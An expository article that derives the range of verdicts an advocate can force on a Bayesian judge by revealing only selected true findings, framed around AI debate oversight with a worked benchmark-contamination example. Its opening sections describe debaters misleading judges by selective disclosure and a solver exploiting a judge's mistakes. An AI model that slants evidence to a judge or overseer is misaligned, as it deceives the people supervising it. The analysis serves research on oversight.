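# The Highest and Lowest Posterior an Advocate Can Reach by Revealing Only Some True Findings

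## True findings, a Bayesian judge and the range of verdicts

Selective disclosure means showing a decision-maker some of the true evidence on a question and holding back the rest, as lawyers do in court and companies do in advertisements. How far it can shift a verdict depends on how strong each item of evidence is and how the items relate to one another. If the decision-maker reasons by the rules of probability, the probability of the disputed hypothesis can be calculated for every selection of true items. The highest and lowest of these probabilities are the limits of what an advocate can achieve using only true evidence.

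The question now has practical interest because of AI debate, a method for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems argue over a question while a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, later used debate in training. One Google model played both the solver of a mathematics problem and the critic of the solution, with a weaker model as judge. The solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes less than a solver trained without a critic. The benefit of debate seems to depend on the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker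 AI Models Do Not*, found that reading a debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while weaker AI judges gained accuracy in some settings and lost it in others.

Even a perfect rule against lying leaves each side free to choose its evidence. In the first experiment that Irving and colleagues ran, two programs saw a handwritten digit that the judge, an image classifier, could not see. Each named a digit, one of them wrongly, and the two took turns uncovering pixels until the judge had six. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the dishonest program could pick pixels that suggested the wrong digit. The judge still got 88.9% of the images right, against 59.4% with six random pixels. The lies that succeeded were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, probably because the programs could uncover only pixels belonging to the digit, so an honest program could not show the empty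 spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) notes that debaters can keep discretion over which correct claims to present even when the verdict is right. Withholding does damage when the judge hears only one adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in experiments published by Michael and colleagues in 2023, many errors by human judges arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A second advocate can repair some of this damage. Debate can beat a single adviser when the judge cannot see the disputed text, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), because it brings the relevant passages to light.

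Current AI systems may make little use of their freedom to omit facts. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations three favourable and three adverse facts about a subject such as a financial product, once with a neutral brief and once with an institution's goal to promote. The goal changed the order of the facts and the wording around them, but rarely changed which facts the models included. These were general-purpose models, though, and training a system to win debates would reward it for omitting facts whenever that helped it win. The highest and lowest reachable verdicts are the limits of what an advocate could achieve by selecting facts, which may be well beyond what current systems attempt.

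### Odds, networks and explaining away

A judge begins with a prior probability for the hypothesis H and ends with a posterior probability, which takes the evidence into account. The arithmetic is simplest in odds. The odds of H are the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. To update on a piece of evidence, the judge multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if H is true as it is if H is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Odds of o convert back into a probability of o/(1 + o).

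The judge may multiply by the likelihood ratio of a second piece of evidence only if the two pieces are independent given whether H is true. Two newspaper reports that copy the same agency story are not independent in this sense, and a judge who multiplied in both would count one source twice. The diagnostic programs of the 1960s assumed this independence everywhere. As van der Gaag and Renooij (2025) recount in *Probabilistic Reasoning with Bayesian Networks*, they did well on small problems but worse on larger ones, where the assumption was often badly wrong. The obvious alternative is a table with a probability for every combination of values, but it quickly becomes too large to use because n yes-or-no variables need 2^n − 1 numbers.

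A Bayesian network avoids both troubles by recording which variables depend directly on which. Each variable is a node in a diagram, and arrows run into it from its parents, the variables that directly influence it. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Each node carries a conditional probability table, which lists how probable its values are for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of any complete state of affairs is then a product with one entry from each table:

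P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Murphy (2006), in *Directed graphical models*, illustrates this with a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off. A burglary has probability 0.001 and an earthquake 0.002. The alarm rings with probability 0.95 if both happen, 0.94 after a burglary alone, 0.29 after an earthquake alone and 0.001 if neither happens. Two neighbours, John and Mary, may phone the owner when they hear it. The five probability tables, one for each variable, need ten numbers in total, while a full list of combinations would need 31.

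With these tables, a ringing alarm raises the probability of a burglary from 0.001 to about 0.37. If the owner then hears of an earthquake, the probability drops to about 0.003, because the earthquake accounts for the alarm. This pattern, in which evidence for one cause of an observed effect lowers the probability of its other causes, is called explaining away. It requires evidence of the effect, so an owner who has heard nothing about the alarm learns nothing about burglars from news of an earthquake. *Probabilistic Inferences in Bayesian Networks* (2010) gives the general rule that when arrows converge on one node, its parents stay independent until there is evidence about that node. That evidence can be indirect, such as a phone call from John. *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* (Druzdzel, 2013) extends the formal analysis to such cases.

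Two causes of one effect do not always compete. Henrion and Druzdzel (2013), in *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning*, work out when they do. For independent causes A and B of an effect C that has occurred, evidence for A lowers the probability of B when

P(C | A and B) × P(C | neither) < P(C | A only) × P(C | B only)

For the alarm, the left side is 0.00095 and the right side is about 0.27, so burglary and earthquake compete strongly as explanations. The inequality reverses when the effect needs both causes. Combustion needs flammable material and an ignition source, so someone who sees smoke and then finds the flammable material has more reason to expect the ignition source.

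### The highest and lowest posterior

Let H be the disputed hypothesis in a Bayesian network, and let E be the set of findings, meaning the variables whose true values the advocate knows and can show to the judge. Write e for those true values. The advocate picks a subset S of E and shows the judge e_S, the values of the findings in S. The judge reports P(H | e_S). The problem is to compute two numbers:

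highest posterior = maximum of P(H | e_S) over all subsets S of E

lowest posterior = minimum of P(H | e_S) over all subsets S of E

The advocate chooses only S, the set of findings to reveal, and cannot change the findings themselves. The reachable interval runs from the lowest posterior the advocate can produce to the highest, and its width is the difference between them. The advocate may reveal nothing, so the interval always contains the prior. Revealing everything gives the total-evidence posterior, P(H | e), which is the standard for assessing a verdict. This standard reflects what the evidence supports. H may be true even when P(H | e) is low, and a slanted selection could then bring the judge closer to the truth by luck. With n findings, the advocate can reach at most 2^n distinct posteriors, so most values in the interval are unreachable.

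The definition assumes a face-value judge, who conditions on the findings shown and infers nothing from how the advocate chose them or from what is missing. A warier judge would also condition on the fact that an interested party made the selection, and might suspect that a missing test result would have hurt the advocate's case. The debate model in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) also assumes a face-value judge. The digit classifier in the pixel experiment comes close to being one in practice, because it had learned from randomly chosen pixels and had no means of treating an adversary's pixels differently.

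### A disputed test score

AI developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, but a score means little if the questions were in the model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents this problem in recent models. After answering one problem from HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other problems from the same test with their reference solutions, in one case including a typo from the original. Over repeated runs it reproduced 96.3% of the test, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. In an experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model averaged 53.3% on six benchmarks when its training data included their questions, and 42.5% when it trained only on clean data.

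Suppose that a new model's score has jumped and two parties dispute whether it saw the test questions. There is an innocent explanation, which is that the model is simply better. The network has six variables:

| Variable | Meaning | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|
| H | The model saw the test questions in training | 0.2 |
| G | The model is better in general | 0.3, independent of H |
| J | Its score on the test jumped | 0.9 if H or G holds (or both), 0.1 if neither |
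| T | Its scores rose on other tests too | 0.8 if G, 0.2 if not |
| R | It completes the test questions word for word | 0.6 if H, 0.1 if not |
| W | Its score holds on freshly written questions | 0.2 if H, 0.8 if not |

The four findings, J, T, R and W, are all true. The judge can only infer G, which is not a finding. Arrows run from H to J, R and W, and from G to J and T.

The probabilities are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, but real cases suggest their general pattern. R has some probability even when H is false, because a model can reproduce a question without having trained on it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* records matches for 12.6% to 14.4% of the questions in the WinoGrande benchmark across all four models tested, but warns that matches can arise because the benchmark's sentences come in twin versions. W is the absence of a familiar warning sign, a drop in success when tasks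 are changed slightly. On 89 coding tasks, the same study found that small changes to the requirements or starting code cut the success rate of another model, Kimi-K3.1-Pro, from 83.8% to 68.0%. The disputed model has shown no such drop, which counts in its favour.

R and W depend on H alone, so each multiplies the odds of H by the same factor whatever else the judge sees. The factor is 0.6/0.1 = 6 for R and 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 for W.

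The effect of J is harder to calculate because G can also cause it. If H is true, J has probability 0.9. If H is false, the judge averages over whether G is true, which gives 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. J alone therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.34 = 45/17, or about 2.65.

T alone has a factor of exactly 1. It is evidence about G, and G tells the judge nothing about H until J comes in. Once the judge has J as well, explaining away begins. The pair J and T has probability

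0.9 × (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.342 if H is true

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.230 if H is false

and the factor for the pair is 0.342/0.230 = 171/115, or about 1.49. The drop from 2.65 comes about through G. T raises the probability of G from 0.3 to 0.63. With G that probable, even a model that never saw the questions had a 0.61 chance of a jump, so the jump is much weaker evidence that this one did. The order in which the judge hears J and T makes no difference to the product.

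The prior odds of H are 1/4. For J and R together the odds become 1/4 × 45/17 × 6, about 3.97, which is a probability of 0.799. The same calculation for every subset gives sixteen posteriors, here with T withheld on the left and T shown on the right:

| Other findings shown | Factor on the odds, without T | Posterior, without T | Factor on the odds, with T | Posterior, with T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
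| None | 1 | 0.200 | 1 | 0.200 |
| J | 2.65 | 0.398 | 1.49 | 0.271 |
| R | 6 | 0.600 | 6 | 0.600 |
| W | 0.25 | 0.059 | 0.25 | 0.059 |
| J, R | 15.88 | **0.799** | 8.92 | 0.690 |
| J, W | 0.66 | 0.142 | 0.37 | 0.085 |
| R, W | 1.5 | 0.273 | 1.5 | 0.273 |
| J, R, W | 3.97 | 0.498 | 2.23 | 0.358 |

An advocate for H can raise the posterior to at most 0.799, by showing the jump and the word-for-word completions and withholding the findings on the other tests and the fresh questions. The opposing advocate can bring it as low as 0.059 by showing only that the score holds on fresh questions, with or without T. The range is 0.740 wide. A judge who saw all four findings would settle at 0.358, so H is somewhat less likely than not on the full record.

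Unlike the other three findings, T affects the posterior only when J is also shown, multiplying the odds of H by about 0.56 in each of the four rows with J. Someone who tested the findings one by one would therefore judge T irrelevant, yet leaving it out of an otherwise complete record raises the posterior from 0.358 to 0.498. The advocate against H gains from showing T only if J has been revealed. With J and W both shown, adding T lowers the posterior from 0.142 to 0.085. This advocate still has no reason to reveal J in order to explain it away. Even certainty about G would only bring the factor for J down to 1, because a model that is better in general has the same 0.9 chance of a jump whether or not it saw the questions.

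Omitting a single finding can also produce most of the possible shift in the judge's posterior. With the full record, the posterior is 0.358. It rises to 0.690 if an advocate for H omits only W, and falls to 0.085 if an opponent omits only R. Listing every subset is easy with four findings, but each further finding doubles the number of subsets, and thirty findings have more than a billion.

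## What to settle before computing

With a billion selections to compare, it helps to know first which ones the advocate could make. The definition of the reachable interval leaves open which facts go on the list of findings, whether the advocate may stay silent, how many findings the judge will hear, how precisely the advocate must report them, and whose probabilities to use. In the benchmark dispute, settling one of these questions can cut the interval's width by more than half.

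### What the advocate may show

A fact belongs on the list if the advocate knows it and can prove it to the judge. A list that is too short makes the interval too narrow. If the analyst overlooks W, the finding that the score holds on fresh questions, the lowest posterior in the dispute rises from 0.059 to 0.200, and the advocate against H seems to have no better move than silence. The standard, which is the posterior on all listed findings, also rises from 0.358 to 0.690. A verdict outside the computed interval is a sign that a finding is missing. A surplus finding, such as a confidential document that the advocate could never produce, is harder to notice because it only makes the interval too wide. The analyst can look for one by checking whether the advocate could show each finding in the two extreme selections.

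The reachable interval also depends on how finely the evidence is divided. Suppose one laboratory tested both for word-for-word completions (R) and for performance on fresh questions (W), and the judge accepts its report only as a whole. R and W then form a single finding with a likelihood ratio of 6 × 1/4 = 1.5. The interval becomes 0.200–0.498, and its width falls from 0.740 to 0.298, although the evidence is the same.

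Letting the advocate withhold findings is a suitable assumption for an advertiser or a litigant with no duty to disclose, but less so for a hearing where the judge can ask questions. A rule that the advocate must show something would change nothing in the benchmark dispute, since T alone leaves the posterior at 0.200. A duty to show a particular finding can matter more. If an extreme depends on hiding something the judge already knows, the analyst has let the advocate withhold too much. For example, if the jump in the score is already public, every selection has to include J. The lowest posterior then becomes 0.085, from J, T and W together, while the highest is still 0.799. Each compulsory finding also halves the number of selections to compare.

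A budget, such as the six pixels in the digit experiment, represents limited time or attention. How hard it is to find the best selection within a budget depends on the network. A budget does not necessarily restrain a slanted advocate. In the dispute, two findings are enough to reach the highest posterior and one is enough to reach the lowest. An honest advocate may have more trouble, because with at most three of the four findings, the closest anyone can bring the judge to 0.358 is 0.398, by revealing J alone. Leaving out a budget that exists in practice can produce an extreme that no advocate could reach, such as one that requires presenting forty findings in a ten-minute hearing.

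### Coarse reports

An advocate who is forbidden to lie could still say "above average" instead of giving the figure. The judge then learns only that the true value lies in a set of values, and updates on the likelihood ratio of the whole set.

Suppose that the record for fresh questions has three possible values instead of two. A large drop in the score has probability 0.5 if the model saw the test questions and 0.05 if it did not. For a small drop the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.15, and for no drop they are 0.2 and 0.8. The model in fact had a small drop. Starting from the prior of 0.2, the advocate can choose among four truthful options:

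| Report | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.200 |
| "A small drop" | 0.3/0.15 = 2 | 0.333 |
| "The score dropped" | 0.8/0.2 = 4 | 0.500 |
| "There was no large drop" | 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53 | 0.116 |

The exact figure supports H. One vague report of it doubles the strength of that support, and another makes the finding count as evidence against H. If the advocate had to give the exact figure or say nothing, this finding could produce only two posteriors, 0.200 and 0.333.

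A finding with k possible values allows 2^(k−1) true reports of this kind, counting silence, because the advocate can rule out or leave open each of the k − 1 false values. If the finding depends on H alone, at most k of these reports need checking, because the best report in favour of H combines the true value with the false values that have the highest likelihood ratios, down to some cut-off. A yes-or-no finding allows only disclosure or silence, so coarse reporting adds nothing to the original dispute unless a single statement may cover several findings, such as "At least one of R and W is true". Four yes-or-no findings have 16 combinations of values, so 2^15 = 32,768 sets of combinations include the true one.

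Coarse reports, such as "the drop was large" in place of the exact figure, need no new kind of inference. *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient* (2013) describes how to enter the evidence that a variable does not have a certain value, by multiplying in a list with a zero for that value and ones for the rest. More zeros rule out more values. To keep the problem one of choosing a subset, the analyst can treat each permitted statement as another finding by adding a yes-or-no node for it, with an arrow from the exact figure. Coarse reports can be ignored if the rules of the debate require exact figures. Otherwise, ignoring them can put real verdicts outside the interval, even if the list of facts is complete.

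### Whose network

The reachable interval has to be computed from the judge's network, because the judge gives the verdict, but the advocate can usually only estimate that network. The total-evidence posterior, the standard for assessing the verdict, should come from the best network available. The two networks can give very different results. For example, a judge might never have considered that the model could simply be better, and might give a jump in the score a probability of only 0.1 unless the model saw the questions. For this judge, J has a likelihood ratio of 9 and T has no effect. The judge's posterior is 0.771 given all four findings, and the highest reachable posterior is 0.931. The fuller network gives 0.358 for all four findings. An analyst can detect such a mismatch by showing the judge a few findings and comparing the probability the judge reports with the calculated one.

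*Bayesian Reasoning in an Abductive Mechanism for Argument Generation and Analysis* (Zukerman, McConachy and Korb, 1998) describes the Nice Argument Generator (NAG), a program for producing arguments that are both persuasive and sound. NAG kept two separate networks, one for the audience's presumed beliefs and one for the system's own best understanding of the subject. It received a proposition to argue for and a target range for that proposition's probability in each network, such as 0.5 to 0.6. It gathered propositions related to the topic, searched its knowledge bases for supporting material, and calculated the effect of the resulting argument in both networks. If either probability missed its range, NAG extended the argument and tried again.

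McConachy, Korb and Zukerman explain in *Deciding What Not to Say* that NAG then shortened the argument by removing premises one at a time and restoring any whose loss took the conclusion outside a target range. NAG also dropped material that made the conclusion too strong. In an argument that a large asteroid struck the Earth 65 million years ago, it left out the giant crater discovered in the Gulf of Mexico because the argument met its targets without it. In a web test with 32 respondents, beliefs tended to move towards the conclusions NAG argued for, though only the largest of four shifts was statistically significant.

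NAG therefore looked for a short argument that was good enough in both networks, rather than for the highest posterior. Removing premises one by one does not guarantee even the shortest such argument. *Exploratory Interaction with a Bayesian Argumentation System* (Zukerman, McConachy and colleagues) gives an example where NAG could have made a stronger case. NAG had argued that a murder suspect was very probably innocent, while conceding that the suspect had fired the gun. When a user told it to exclude that proposition, it concluded that the suspect was almost certainly innocent.

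The audience network could also include errors of reasoning. In *A Cognitive Model of Argumentation*, Korb, McConachy and Zukerman included overconfidence, base-rate neglect and a bias towards existing beliefs, with a setting for how far NAG was allowed to exploit them. A face-value judge makes none of these errors, so an interval computed for such a judge leaves out what an advocate could gain from them.

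### Relevance depends on what else the judge has seen

Once the list and the network are settled, the obvious way to save work is to discard irrelevant findings, but most methods for doing this start from one fixed body of evidence. In sensitivity-to-evidence analysis, an analyst works out how the posterior on that evidence would change if some of the findings were missing or different. *Cautious Propagation in Bayesian Networks* (Jensen, 2013) describes a calculation that gives the probabilities of many subsets of the evidence at once, including the full record minus any single finding, and seldom takes more than twice as long as the standard method. It does not cover every subset, and Jensen sees no easy way to do so unless there are very few findings.

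The term "sufficient" needs care in this analysis when the question is about slanted selections, because its definitions differ. Jensen calls a subset sufficient if it makes the hypothesis nearly as probable as the full record does, or more probable. By that definition J and R together are sufficient in the benchmark dispute, although they give the judge a posterior of 0.799 and the full record gives 0.358. Kjærulff (2005), *Analyses in Bayesian Networks*, requires the two posteriors to be almost equal, which excludes J and R.

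Kjærulff also separates redundant findings from irrelevant ones. A man finds his lawn wet and wonders whether he left the sprinkler on. The prior probability that he did is 0.1, and the wet lawn raises it to 0.51. A neighbour's dry lawn has no effect alone, but together with the wet lawn it suggests that there was no rain and raises the probability to 0.988. A second dry lawn raises it to 0.9999. Either dry-lawn finding is redundant, since removing it alone barely changes the posterior, but removing both returns the posterior to 0.51. A finding is irrelevant only if it is redundant in every subset of the findings, and checking that directly takes exponential time.

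A quicker test, called d-separation, uses the network's arrows. A path between two nodes can follow arrows in either direction. It is open if, at every node where two of its arrows meet head to head, the judge has seen that node or one of its descendants, and the judge has seen none of the path's other nodes. If every path between two nodes is closed, they are d-separated, and learning about one does not change the judge's beliefs about the other. *Bayes-Ball* (Shachter, 2013) gives an algorithm that checks this in time proportional to the size of the network.

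Meekes, Renooij and van der Gaag, in *Relevance of Evidence in Bayesian Networks*, use this test to define two sets. The given-evidence sensitivity set contains each finding shown that is not d-separated from the hypothesis given the other findings shown. Withdrawing or changing one of these may affect the posterior. The potential-evidence sensitivity set contains the hypothesis itself and each unobserved node that is not d-separated from it given all the findings shown. Observing one of these may affect the posterior. Meekes and colleagues warn that both sets can change whenever someone adds or removes an observation.

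T and J show what goes wrong if an advocate ignores that warning. Suppose the judge has seen R and W but not J. The only path from T to H is T ← G → J ← H. Both arrows at J point into it, so the path is closed while J is unseen, and T is in neither set. An advocate who discarded T at this point would miss the four selections that include both T and J.

In the current dispute, that mistake leaves both extremes unchanged and makes only the total-evidence posterior wrong. If J were public, the lowest posterior would also be wrong, at 0.142 instead of 0.085. Even the highest posterior would be wrong if T had a different value, with the model's scores not having risen on other tests. J and T together would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.558/0.110, or about 5.07, and adding R would bring the judge's posterior to 0.884. Leaving out T would give 0.799. The d-separation test cannot detect the difference,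 because it uses only the arrows and not the values.

Computing relevance on the full record fails for another reason. Once the judge knows the exact drop on fresh questions, the statement that there was no large drop adds no information, so it falls outside the given-evidence sensitivity set. Yet that statement turned this finding into evidence against H.

### Pruning that is safe for every selection

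A safe rule has to work whatever the advocate reveals. The first step is to keep H, all the findings on the list, and all their ancestors, meaning every node from which the arrows lead to one of them, and to delete everything else. The second step is to delete any part of the remaining network that is not connected to H, ignoring the direction of the arrows, along with the findings in it.

Non-ancestors can be deleted because only the queried variable, the observed variables and their ancestors affect the calculation. *Probabilistic Inference in Influence Diagrams* (2013) also uses this standard result, which Baker and Boult (2013) prove in *Pruning Bayesian Networks for Efficient Computation* by removing childless nodes that are neither observed nor of interest. The probabilities of such a node's values add up to 1 whatever its parents are, so the node contributes nothing. Removing it may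 leave another such node, so the step repeats. Keeping the ancestors of every finding on the list also keeps those needed for any smaller selection. Disconnected parts can then be deleted safely because no selection can open a path that does not exist.

The order of the two steps matters. Suppose the benchmark network also contains the model's price and its sales, with arrows into sales from price and from J. Price is a finding, but the sales figures are secret. Deleting non-ancestors first removes sales, which leaves price unconnected to H, so the second step can remove price. If the advocate could show the sales figures, both would have to stay, because a low price might explain high sales that would otherwise suggest a jump in the score. Similarly, T stays because J is a finding and links G to H. If J could never be shown, J, T and G would all be deleted. The arrows alone cannot justify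 any further deletion, because for every finding that remains, some selection of the others opens a path to H.

Stronger pruning is still useful once the search has fixed a particular selection. Lin and Druzdzel (2013), in *Computational Advantages of Relevance Reasoning in Bayesian Belief Networks*, report that relevance methods sped up inference almost a thousandfold in a very large medical network. Baker and Boult caution that nodes pruned for one body of evidence may be needed again when more evidence arrives. Their simplest remedy is to prune the original network again each time, which takes time proportional to the number of arrows. A search over selections can do the same for each selection, starting from the safely pruned network.

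## Networks where the extremes can be read off

Dozens of findings can remain after pruning, and a search would have to compare every selection of them. Some networks make that search unnecessary. In the simplest ones, each finding multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed factor, so an advocate can decide separately whether to reveal each one.

### Independent findings

Suppose that H is either true or false and that the findings are independent of one another given H, so that their likelihood ratios multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

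log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + sum of log(likelihood ratio) over the findings shown

Each finding adds the same amount to the log odds whatever else the judge has seen, so Kovařík and Carey sort the findings into those for the hypothesis, those against it and those that are irrelevant. Since the posterior rises with the odds, it follows without further proof that the highest posterior comes from showing every finding with a likelihood ratio above 1, and the lowest from showing every finding with a ratio below 1.

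Suppose the prior is 0.2 and five findings have ratios of 6, 3, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.25. Revealing only the first three multiplies the odds by 27 and gives the highest posterior, 0.871. Revealing only the other two divides the odds by 8 and gives the lowest, 0.030. Revealing all five gives 0.458. Both extremes can be found from the five ratios without calculating the posterior for each of the 32 possible selections.

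An advocate who can reveal at most k findings shows the k strongest in the favourable pile, or the whole pile if it has fewer than k. In the example, a limit of two lowers the highest posterior to 0.818 and leaves the lowest unchanged. The debaters in Kovařík and Carey's model must instead make a fixed number of arguments, so one whose pile runs out may have to reveal evidence for the other side.

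Picking the strongest findings first can fail if some take longer to present than others. With four minutes available, a finding with a ratio of 6 that needs all four multiplies the odds by 6, while two findings with ratios of 3 that need two minutes each multiply them by 9. The analyst can instead fill in a table of the best combined ratio for each number of minutes, considering one finding at a time.

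If the findings are independent given H, the highest odds times the lowest odds must equal the prior odds times the odds on the full record, because both products contain every likelihood ratio once and the prior odds twice. In the benchmark dispute the two products differ (0.248 and 0.139) because J and T are not independent given H. The method also requires H to have only two values, since with three rival hypotheses a finding can raise the odds of one against the second and lower its odds against the third.

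### Independent groups

J and T interact in the benchmark dispute, but as a pair they are independent of R and W given H. An analyst can find such groups in the pruned network by linking any parents of H to one another, ignoring the direction of all arrows, and removing H. Findings that are still connected form a group. The parents of H are linked because fixing the value of H can make them dependent on one another. In the dispute, H has no parents, and removing it leaves J and T connected through G, with R and W each on their own.

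Findings in different groups are independent given H, so the likelihood ratio of any selection is the product of one ratio from each group. These ratios are all positive, so taking the largest ratio from each group gives the largest product, and taking the smallest from each gives the smallest.

The dispute needs 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 ratios in place of 16:

| Group | Ratios of its subsets | Highest | Lowest |
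|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1, 6 | 6 | 1 |
| W | 1, 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| J and T | 1, 2.65 (J), 1 (T), 1.49 (both) | 2.65 | 1 |

The products are 15.88 and 0.25, which give the same extremes as before, 0.799 and 0.059. The saving grows quickly with the number of findings, and thirty findings in ten groups of three need only 80 ratios. Whether the calculation is feasible depends on the size of the largest group rather than the total number of findings.

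When the advocate can reveal only a limited number of findings, the analyst works out each group's best likelihood ratio for every number of reveals, then merges the groups one at a time, trying every way to divide the reveals between them. Ranking findings by their individual ratios can miss the best set. Suppose two computer logs each contain a date that alone is no evidence about H, but the dates match with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.1 if it is false, so matching dates have a joint ratio of 8. Two other findings are independent and have ratios of 2 each. An advocate who can reveal two findings and ranked them individually would choose the independent pair and reach a joint ratio of only 4.

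### Trees of two-valued variables

A single group can still have too many subsets to list. The number of findings matters much less if every variable has two values and the network is a tree, meaning it is connected and no node has more than one parent. In such a tree, the true value of each finding either never lowers the posterior on H or never raises it, whatever else the judge has seen. The proof is short algebra except for one step, which uses a published theorem.

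The first step is to make H the root. Zwiernik and Smith (2009), in *Implicit inequality constraints in a binary tree model*, note that a tree of two-valued variables describes the same probabilities whichever node is the root. The analyst can therefore point all the arrows away from H and recalculate the conditional probability tables with Bayes' rule.

Next, we label one value of each variable high and the other low. For H, the high value is true. Moving outward from H, the high value of each new node is the one that is more probable when the parent is high than when the parent is low. This makes every link positive. No later link can conflict with these labels, because each node has only one parent.

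The third step is to show that high values go together across the whole tree. For any two complete states of affairs x and y, let x ∧ y be the state that takes the lower of their two values at each node, and x ∨ y the state that takes the higher. The claim is that

P(x) × P(y) ≤ P(x ∧ y) × P(x ∨ y)

This property is called multivariate total positivity of order two, or MTP2. For a single link, let a be the probability that the child is high when its parent is high, and b the probability that it is high when its parent is low. The two sides of the inequality can differ only if one of x and y has only the parent high and the other has only the child high. The inequality then becomes (1 − a)b ≤ a(1 − b), which simplifies to b ≤ a, and the relabelling guarantees this. The probability of a complete state is the root's probability times one entry from each link's table. The root contributes equally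 to both sides, so multiplying the inequalities for all the links proves the claim for the tree. Fallat, Lauritzen and colleagues (2015), in *Total positivity in Markov structures*, prove a more general version for networks built from clusters that overlap in at most one variable.

The judge has seen some findings and not others, so the inequality must still hold after we fix the findings shown and sum over the rest. If x and y agree on the fixed values, so do x ∧ y and x ∨ y, so the inequality holds for the remaining variables. Proving that it also holds after summing over the unseen variables is harder and requires the theorem, which Fallat and colleagues take from earlier work by Karlin and Rinott.

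Now let X be a finding that the judge has not yet seen, and sum over everything except X and H. What remains is

P(H high, X high | e_S) × P(H low, X low | e_S) ≥ P(H high, X low | e_S) × P(H low, X high | e_S)

Equivalently, the posterior on H is at least as high when X is high as when X is low. Before the judge sees X, the posterior is a weighted average of these two posteriors, so it lies between them. Revealing that X is high therefore cannot lower the posterior, and revealing that X is low cannot raise it.

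An advocate reaches the highest posterior by showing every finding whose true value is high, and the lowest by showing every finding whose true value is low. Each posterior takes one calculation to find, however many findings there are.

The directions can also be found more quickly by multiplying correlations. Côté, Cossette and Marceau (2025), in *Tree-structured Ising models under mean parameterization*, prove that the correlation between any two nodes of such a tree is the product of the correlations along the path between them. If the links between H and a finding have correlations of 0.8, −0.5 and 0.5, the finding's correlation with H is −0.2, so learning that the finding is true never raises the probability of H. An odd number of negative links on the path is enough to show this. Each imperfect link also brings the product closer to zero, which is why remote findings tend to be weak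 evidence.

### A budget on a tree

A budget makes the problem harder because findings in the same branch of a tree overlap. Suppose the parties dispute another model, and the network now includes a hidden variable M, whether the model has memorised the test. The other five variables below are findings, all true. The prior probability of H is again 0.2.

| Variable | Parent | True if parent is true | True if parent is false |
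|---|---|---|---|
| M: The model has memorised the test | H | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C: It completes test questions word for word | M | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| S: It repeats a typo from a reference solution | M | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| F: Its score holds on fresh questions | M | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| L: Its download log lists a site with the test | H | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| D: Its developer ran a filter against test questions | H | 0.3 | 0.6 |

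C, S and L favour H, while F and D count against it. C and S are individually the strongest findings for H, but both support it by showing that the model memorised the test, so each adds less once the judge has seen the other.

To deal with the overlap, define for each node the ratio

λ = P(findings shown in its branch | node high) / P(the same findings | node low)

where a node's branch consists of the node and everything below it. The branch affects the node's parent by multiplying the parent's own λ by a factor, called a message. The child may be high or low, so the message averages over both:

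message = (aλ + 1 − a) / (bλ + 1 − b)

The message rises with λ whenever a is greater than b, which the relabelling ensures for every link that carries information. The advocate therefore does best by maximising λ in each branch with the reveals that branch receives. The only trade-off between branches comes from dividing the reveals among them.

The algorithm works from the ends of the tree towards H:

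1. A hidden node with nothing below it has λ = 1.
2. For any other node that the advocate does not show, try every way to divide the available reveals among its children. Multiply the children's messages, and keep the largest product for each number of reveals.
3. Showing a finding whose value is high uses one reveal and makes its λ infinite. Its message becomes a/b, and nothing below it matters any more.
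4. At H, multiply the best ratio for the whole budget by the prior odds.

To find the lowest posterior, the analyst keeps the smallest products. Revealing a finding whose value is low sets λ to zero, so the message becomes (1 − a)/(1 − b). An analyst who uses the original labels must keep both the highest and lowest ratios for every branch, because a negative link turns the lowest ratio below it into the highest message above it.

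In the example, C multiplies the odds of M by 0.9/0.1 = 9 and S multiplies them by 8. With one reveal, the highest λ for M is 9, and with two it is 72. The messages from M to H are

one reveal: (0.8 × 9 + 0.2) / (0.1 × 9 + 0.9) = 4.11

two reveals: (0.8 × 72 + 0.2) / (0.1 × 72 + 0.9) = 7.14

The second finding multiplies the odds of M by 8 but the odds of H by only 1.74. L has a ratio of 3 and sits in a branch of its own. With a budget of two, the advocate for H can spend both reveals under M for a ratio of 7.14, or one under M and one on L for 4.11 × 3 = 12.33. The results for every useful budget are:

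| Budget | Best selection for H | Highest posterior | Best selection against H | Lowest posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 0.507 | F | 0.098 |
| 2 | C, L | 0.755 | F, D | 0.051 |
| 3 or more | C, S, L | 0.843 | F, D | 0.051 |

Choosing the two strongest single findings, C and S, would have given only 0.641. The full record gives 0.670.

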